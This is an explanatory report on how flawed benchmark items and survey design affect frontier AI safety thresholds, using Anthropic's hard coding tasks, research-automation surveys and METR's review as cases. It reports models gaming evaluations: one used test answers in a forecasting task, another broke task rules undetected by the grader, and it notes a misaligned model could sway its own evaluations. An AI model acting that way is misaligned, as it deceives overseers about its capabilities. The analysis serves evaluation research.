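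Evaluators can publish corrected scores while keeping the frozen version. If the rest of the set-up is the same, they need new runs only on items whose wording has changed. Even if all the corrections in the worked example changed the wording, rerunning three models on the 100 corrected items would take 300 attempts instead of 1,500. Running each new model on both versions for the first year would add more links between the versions while the older models are still available.

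## Setting and checking safety thresholds when some items are wrong

A forecaster who doesn't know how many items are flawed can publish a range of dates, but a developer about to release a model has to decide which safeguards it needs. That decision may depend partly on whether a score is above or below a fixed threshold. When the score is close to the threshold, a few flawed items can change which side it falls on.

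### What scores decide

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a policy that links safeguards to levels of capability. At all three companies, people make the final decision, and most scores only determine which models they examine more closely. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework attaches "indicative thresholds" to automated tests. A model that crosses one gets a deeper investigation, and an internal advisory group weighs the results. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses early-warning tests with alert thresholds, which are meant to flag a model before it reaches a dangerous level of capability.

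Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter protections at higher levels. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, one team tests the model and writes a report, a second team critiques the report, and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive choose the level.

Scores also affect how much testing a model gets. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 quotes the rule that a model needs a comprehensive assessment if it is "notably more capable" than its predecessors. A model meets that standard if automated tests show a gain equivalent to at least a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods have accumulated. Otherwise, it needs no further testing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got only automated tests,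 with no human-participant trials or probing by outside experts. If automated tests mark correct work as wrong, a company could therefore skip the assessment most likely to reveal the mistake.

Companies can use the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code calls for scientifically rigorous evaluations with valid and reproducible results, and for a safety margin that allows for uncertainty in the risk assessment. It doesn't specify a maximum share of flawed items or a method for calculating the margin.

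In 2024, OpenAI argued that its safety work had to include careful examination of the tests, because they could underestimate or overestimate a model's abilities. It later warned in its audit of SWE-bench Pro that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, which are a company's arguments that a model is safe enough to release.

### Which way each error points

In a rule-out test, false failures can hide a dangerous capability, while false passes can trigger safeguards too early. False failures are more dangerous when a company uses several tests and one low score is enough to clear a model. Anthropic reasons this way about its Internal AI Research Evaluation Suite 2, a set of research tasks. A model that can't do most of these tasks would not meet expectations for an entry-level researcher, so failure is strong evidence that it can't replace one. This reasoning is sound as long as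 the failures are genuine. But suppose a dangerous model takes five tests, each with an independent 10% chance of wrongly scoring it below the threshold. If one low score is enough, the company will clear the model 41% of the time.

Companies can make this worse by retiring the tests that their models pass. In May 2025, Anthropic used two tests to check whether its models could do software tasks that take people two to eight hours. On a data-cleaning task from METR, where the threshold was success in 20% of attempts, Opus 4 succeeded in 33% and Sonnet 4 in 28%. Anthropic declared the test saturated and no longer valid for ruling out the capability. Both models scored below its threshold on the remaining test, a set of coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Dropping a test that is too easy makes sense, but a company that keeps doing so ends up relying on the tests its models fail, where false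 failures are most likely to matter.

A poor set-up can also make a model look weaker than it is. On Suite 2, Opus 4 scored 0.355 and Sonnet 4 scored 0.365, while the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.440. Anthropic suspected that the prompts and settings, which it had mainly optimized for the older model, were partly to blame. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 sped up a program for AI chips 190-fold with Anthropic's standard scaffold and 427-fold with an experimental one. Anthropic equated a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours of expert work, so the model passed that mark only with the experimental scaffold.

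False passes occur in safety tests too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 describes two attempts at a forecasting task that appeared to beat an expert's result. Staff read the records of the attempts and found that the model had used the test answers while building its forecast. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes optimization tasks with rules about which methods the model could use. The scaffold kept prompting the model to look for further improvements, and the model often broke the rules without the grader detecting it. Anthropic stopped treating scores on those versions of the task as reliable.

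An automated review for Opus 4.6 found grading failures and other faults that could have affected scores. Anthropic judged that they didn't change the overall picture, partly because it ran each test 30 times and usually reported the highest score. Taking the highest score protects against occasional false failures, but not against a grader that rejects a correct solution every time. It also makes false passes more likely to count. If 2% of attempts produce a false pass, the chance of at least one in 30 attempts is 45%.

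Some safety test results are far enough from the threshold that even many grading errors wouldn't change the conclusion. In one trial, people used a model to plan laboratory work in virology, and experts counted the critical mistakes in each plan. An average of 1.8 or fewer would have meant that Anthropic couldn't rule out a dangerous level of help. An overly strict expert would make the model look safer by counting harmless mistakes as critical. Plans made with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical mistakes, so nearly three-quarters of those would have had to be harmless to bring the average down to 1.8.

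### Anthropic's hard coding tasks

Anthropic's coding test had much less room for error. It was meant to detect a "checkpoint", the ability to do a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software tasks without help. Anthropic aimed to have its ASL-3 security measures, which protect a model's weights from theft, in place or nearly so by the time its models reached the checkpoint.

The test consists of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified that reviewers expected to take an engineer more than an hour. Anthropic used 42 of them at first and 45 from Sonnet 4.5 onwards. The threshold is an average pass rate above 50% over ten runs, or more than 22.5 of the 45 tasks. We calculated the last column of the table, which shows how many tasks would have to be impossible for the model's pass rate on the rest to exceed 50%, assuming it failed all the impossible ones.

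| Model | Tasks passed | Pass rate | Impossible tasks needed to clear the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.4 of 42 | 36.7% | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 16.6 of 42 | 39.5% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.4 of 42 | 43.8% | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.4 of 45 | 45.3% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21 of 45 | 46.7% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.24 of 45 | 47.2% | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.7 of 45 | 48.2% | 2 |

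Scores did stall just under the threshold. They rose by nearly six points in the four months from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5, but by only three points in the five months from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6. The last four models scored within about two tasks of the threshold. Sonnet 4.6 came closest, less than one task short, and two impossible tasks would have been enough to keep it below the threshold.

The change from 42 tasks to 45 may also have mattered. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 passed 50.6% and 51.7% of the original 42 tasks, above the threshold, if they failed all three added tasks, but only 43% and 45% if they passed all three. Anthropic's published totals aren't enough to tell which case is closer to the truth.

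### Was the bar out of reach?

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it examined. If the same share of Anthropic's 45 hard tasks had been impossible, no model could have solved more than about 18 of them (40.6%), so even a highly capable model would have fallen short of the 50% threshold.

The reported scores rule this out. Opus 4.1 scored 43.8%, and every later model in the table did better. More recent results lower the possible share of impossible tasks further. Claude Opus 5 failed only about 15 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified in Vals AI's tests. Even if all 15 were among the 45 hard tasks, it passed the other 30, so at most about a third of the hard tasks are impossible to pass.

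The 59.4% figure is a poor guide to how many tasks in Anthropic's subset are flawed. OpenAI audited tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved, while Anthropic chose tasks by how long they would take, and the overlap is unknown. The 59.4% also includes tasks that were extremely difficult but not impossible. OpenAI flagged at least 16% of the tasks in the whole benchmark. The rate among hard tasks is probably higher, since reviewers of the original SWE-bench rejected long tasks more often.

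A rate of 16% would mean about seven flawed tasks. If no model could pass them, Opus 4.1 and every later model in the table passed more than half of the sound tasks. But models sometimes pass flawed tasks, and GPT-5.2 may have passed 38% of those that OpenAI flagged. If Anthropic's models also passed 38% of the seven flawed hard tasks, Sonnet 4.6 passed 50.1% of the sound ones and Opus 4.6 passed 48.9%.

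Flawed tasks therefore probably kept at least one model below the bar, but proving it would require results for each task. Anthropic calls the 45 tasks "valid", but they are all the tasks in SWE-bench Verified estimated to take more than an hour, so it didn't remove any for having faulty tests. OpenAI's audit came out six days after the Sonnet 4.6 results, so Anthropic couldn't have used it. But Brand and Denain's earlier estimate of a 5–10% error rate for the whole benchmark was available, and even 5% of 45 is about two tasks.

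The practical harm was probably small, because few decisions still depended on the test by the time scores got close to the threshold. Anthropic had already applied ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 as a precaution, because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. By September 2025, it said its models were arguably at the coding checkpoint and that it had met the security standard. Sonnet 4 was released at the lower ASL-2, but 12 of the 42 tasks would have had to be impossible for its score to pass the threshold.

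### What decided once the tests were saturated

A model reaches Anthropic's next threshold, AI R&D-4, if it could do the entire job of a junior remote researcher at the company. It then needs ASL-3 security and a written case explaining how Anthropic has reduced the risks from the model pursuing harmful goals of its own.

Suite 2 was one of the main automated tests for the AI R&D-4 threshold. Anthropic would be confident that a model scoring below 0.6 had not reached the threshold, and would scrutinize models with higher scores more closely. Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.514 in September 2025, and Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 two months later. Opus 4.6 then passed most of the automated tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a staff survey. It called the case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model".

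In earlier Anthropic surveys, none of 4 researchers thought Opus 4 could fully replace a junior researcher, and neither did any of 7 for Sonnet 4.5 or any of 18 for Opus 4.5. The criteria were lenient, since Anthropic would rule out the threshold if fewer than half of the participants thought the model could replace a junior researcher and their median estimate of the productivity gain was below threefold. Eight of the 18 people in the Opus 4.5 survey could have said yes and Anthropic could still have ruled out the threshold, even though most of the 18 were among the company's heaviest users of its coding tool.

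For Opus 4.6, Anthropic set no bar in advance. It asked 16 employees whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, with better scaffolding and tools. Eleven considered this unlikely, three considered it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic contacted the five who gave the more worrying answers, some of which seemed to conflict with their other responses. It concluded that they had misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, and reported that none of the 16 believed Opus 4.6 met it.

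Anthropic also changed who took part in the survey. The Opus 4.5 survey drew mainly on the 30 heaviest users, while the Opus 4.6 survey deliberately included people from other research and maintenance roles. The average estimated productivity gain fell from 220% to 152%, although the median stayed at 100%. Both samples are defensible, since heavy users know the model better but may have work that is unusually easy to automate. But because the sample changed, readers can't tell from the lower average whether Opus 4.6 was less useful than Opus 4.5.

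### METR's review of the February 2026 risk report

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used the survey as its main evidence that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in the original report.

One problem was that Anthropic counted one of the five people it contacted as a no, although that person had never directly answered the question. The correct result was 15 people who thought the model probably fell short and one missing answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this in a revised report.

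METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes deeper problems that this correction would not fix. The survey's lowest option was "<50%", so if all 16 employees had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a researcher within three months, the result would have been a unanimous no. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1% or letting respondents enter any percentage.

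METR also thought the survey's wording could have encouraged reassuring answers. Employees read that the survey was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model needed ASL-4 safeguards, and the key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR doubted that people can accurately judge how much AI affects their work, because of its own experiments with software developers. It considered the small sample a lesser problem.

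Contacting only the people with worrying answers could introduce another bias. Some of the 11 employees who answered "unlikely" may have misunderstood the question too, but nobody asked them. The same bias can arise in a benchmark audit when staff check surprising passes for cheating but don't check failures for faulty graders. Each check may be fair by itself, but one-sided checking can only make the model look safer. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five employees, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

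Even an accurate survey would have missed part of the risk. AI could greatly speed up AI research without fully replacing a researcher, for example by running all the experiments while people choose the research direction, so METR thought ruling out full automation was not enough. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, and METR wanted an explicit argument that automating it would become dangerous sooner than automating research in fields such as biology or cybersecurity. METR also recommended tracking measures that might give earlier signs of AI progress, such as spending on AI research and improvements in algorithmic efficiency.

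METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of outside evidence, including its own tests and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated any risky field of science. METR (2026) made a similar argument in a separate review, which judged the risk of Opus 4.6 sabotaging its users or developers to be very low but not negligible. This is good evidence about Opus 4.6, but evidence from public use isn't available when a company is deciding whether to release a model.

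METR was not fully independent either. Its review went through Anthropic's publication process under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could veto it. Anthropic made no redactions. METR hopes to limit the company's control to redactions in future.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi also considered ASL-3 correct for the model but wrote that Anthropic's process "is breaking down" and might not give the right answer for the model's successor. A later post, *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), noted that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an outside review of the August 2026 report but had not requested one.

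### The case against relying on one benchmark

Developers have good reasons not to rely on one benchmark to decide whether a model has crossed a safety threshold. Anthropic's automated research tests mostly consist of short, well-defined tasks, whereas a researcher has to plan work over several weeks, communicate with colleagues and recover from mistakes. A model could therefore pass every short task and still be unable to do a researcher's job. Experts can account for this difference when they assess a model. Anthropic also tries to avoid underestimating its models by testing several versions from different stages of training, including some without safety training, and using the highest score.

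A stronger argument is that a company can avoid borderline decisions by adding safeguards before it is sure they are necessary. If it takes the same precautions whether a model is just above or just below a threshold, a flawed item can't cause a wrong decision. After Opus 4.5, Anthropic committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable. That report is the main extra requirement at AI R&D-4, so a model's exact position near the threshold no longer mattered much for compliance.

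This works only while a company can afford the precautions. The threshold above AI R&D-4 is the ability to cause dramatic acceleration in AI progress, and it requires security strong enough to stop national governments from stealing the model. A company is unlikely to pay for that years early, so it will eventually need a way to measure whether the threshold is near.

Combining several kinds of evidence also helps less if they share the same faults. The same scaffold may hold a model back on every coding task, and the same employees may design the tests, use the model and answer the survey. Anthropic also used Opus 4.6, under time pressure, to debug the software for the model's own evaluations. Anthropic found no sign that the model had harmful goals and didn't consider this a significant risk, but acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the tests meant to measure it. Several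 kinds of evidence are still better than one if someone checks each for errors.

### Setting a bar with a margin

To set a more robust threshold, evaluators can first decide what success rate on sound items would be dangerous, then calculate what score a model with that ability might get on the actual test. The calculation should use the highest plausible share of items that reject correct work and assume no lucky passes, which would only raise the score.

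Suppose a company considers a model dangerous if it can do 50% of a certain kind of task. Its test has 200 tasks, and an audit suggests that between 10% and 20% of them reject all correct work. With 20% flawed, a model at the danger level would score 40% on average, and sampling noise could lower this further. The standard error of a 40% score on 200 tasks is about 3.5 points. To catch 95% of models at the danger level, the company should set the threshold at 34.3%, which is 1.645 standard errors below 40%.

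The table compares this bar with two alternatives, assuming 15% of the tasks are in fact flawed. One is to keep the bar at 50% and ignore the flaws. The other is to find and remove the 30 flawed tasks, then set the bar at 43.7%, which leaves a margin only for sampling noise on the remaining 170.

| True success rate | Crosses 50% bar | Crosses 34.3% bar | Crosses 43.7% bar after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
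| 30% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 35% | under 1% | 8% | 1% |
| 40% | under 1% | 47% | 15% |
| 50% | 1% | 99% | 95% |
| 60% | 58% | over 99% | over 99% |

The 50% threshold almost never flags a model at the danger level, and it misses about four in ten models well above that level. The 34.3% threshold flags nearly all of them, but almost half the time it also flags a model with a true success rate of 40%, which is below the danger level. A company that tested ten such models a year would get about five false alarms. Removing the flawed tasks would cut this to one or two, and the company can compare the cost of the extra alarms with that of a full audit.

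A margin can't make up for having too few tasks. If up to 20% of Anthropic's 45 hard coding tasks were flawed, the same calculation would set the threshold at 28%, and all seven models in the earlier table scored higher than that. Even with no flawed tasks, the threshold would be about 38%, and only Sonnet 4 scored below that. Averaging over ten runs doesn't solve this, because the main uncertainty is whether these 45 tasks are typical of the work Anthropic wants to measure.

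False alarms are easier to accept if crossing the bar leads to more tests instead of immediate restrictions. Anthropic uses this approach for some virology tasks. Scores below 50% rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards, scores above 80% indicate that the model needs them, and scores in between lead to further evaluation. The upper bar needs a margin for false passes. In the example with 200 tasks, if up to 5% of tasks accept any answer, a model at the danger level could average 52.5%. Adding 1.645 standard errors gives an upper bar of about 58%. A company using these bars would investigate any model that scored between 34% and 58%, and could apply temporary safeguards while it did so.

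### Checking scores near the bar

When a score is close to the threshold, reviewers should examine every failed item to see whether the model's work was correct. Sonnet 4.6 failed about 23 of the 45 hard tasks in an average run. Having engineers read those attempts would take little effort compared with a new safety trial, and two correct attempts wrongly marked as failures would have been enough to change the result.

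Reviewers should check the passes as carefully as the failures, or the review will push the score in only one direction. Ideally, they shouldn't know which model produced the work or how far that model's score is from the threshold. If the company can review only a sample, it should draw passes and failures at random and estimate the error rate in each group.

Skilled people should also take the same test and be scored by the same grader. Suppose engineers solve nearly all the tasks, as judged by other engineers, but the automated tests accept only 80% of their solutions. A threshold meant to be half the engineers' success rate should then be about 40%, not 50%.

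Anthropic already compares models' scores with human scores on some biology tests. For one set of virology questions, the threshold is the experts' average score, 22.1%. This partly corrects for errors in the answer key, which lower the scores of both experts and models. The correction fails if a model has memorized the wrong answers or if experts and models answer different questions. On another test, about engineering harmless organisms, biologists with doctorates scored 14% on a subset of the questions. Comparing that with Sonnet 4.6's 59% on the full set could be misleading if the subset was harder or had a larger share of flawed questions.

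### Reopening a decision after a correction

A policy should also specify what happens when somebody finds errors after a model's release. The company could promise to rescore every model still in use within 30 days of a credible audit, including models used only by its own staff. Rescoring takes little effort if the company has saved the models' output on each item, except where a correction changes the wording of a task.

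If a corrected score rises above the threshold, the company should apply the stricter safeguards while it investigates. If a correction moves a score back below the threshold, the company should keep the existing safeguards until new tests confirm the result, because removing them by mistake could do more harm than keeping them for a few extra weeks. The company should also publish the old and new scores and explain its decision, even when the safeguards stay the same.

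Under such a rule, Anthropic would have rechecked its 45 hard tasks after OpenAI's audit in February 2026. The safeguards for Sonnet 4.6 would probably not have changed, since the model already had ASL-3 protections. But Anthropic would have learned whether its models had really fallen short of the checkpoint or had scored below it because of faulty tests.
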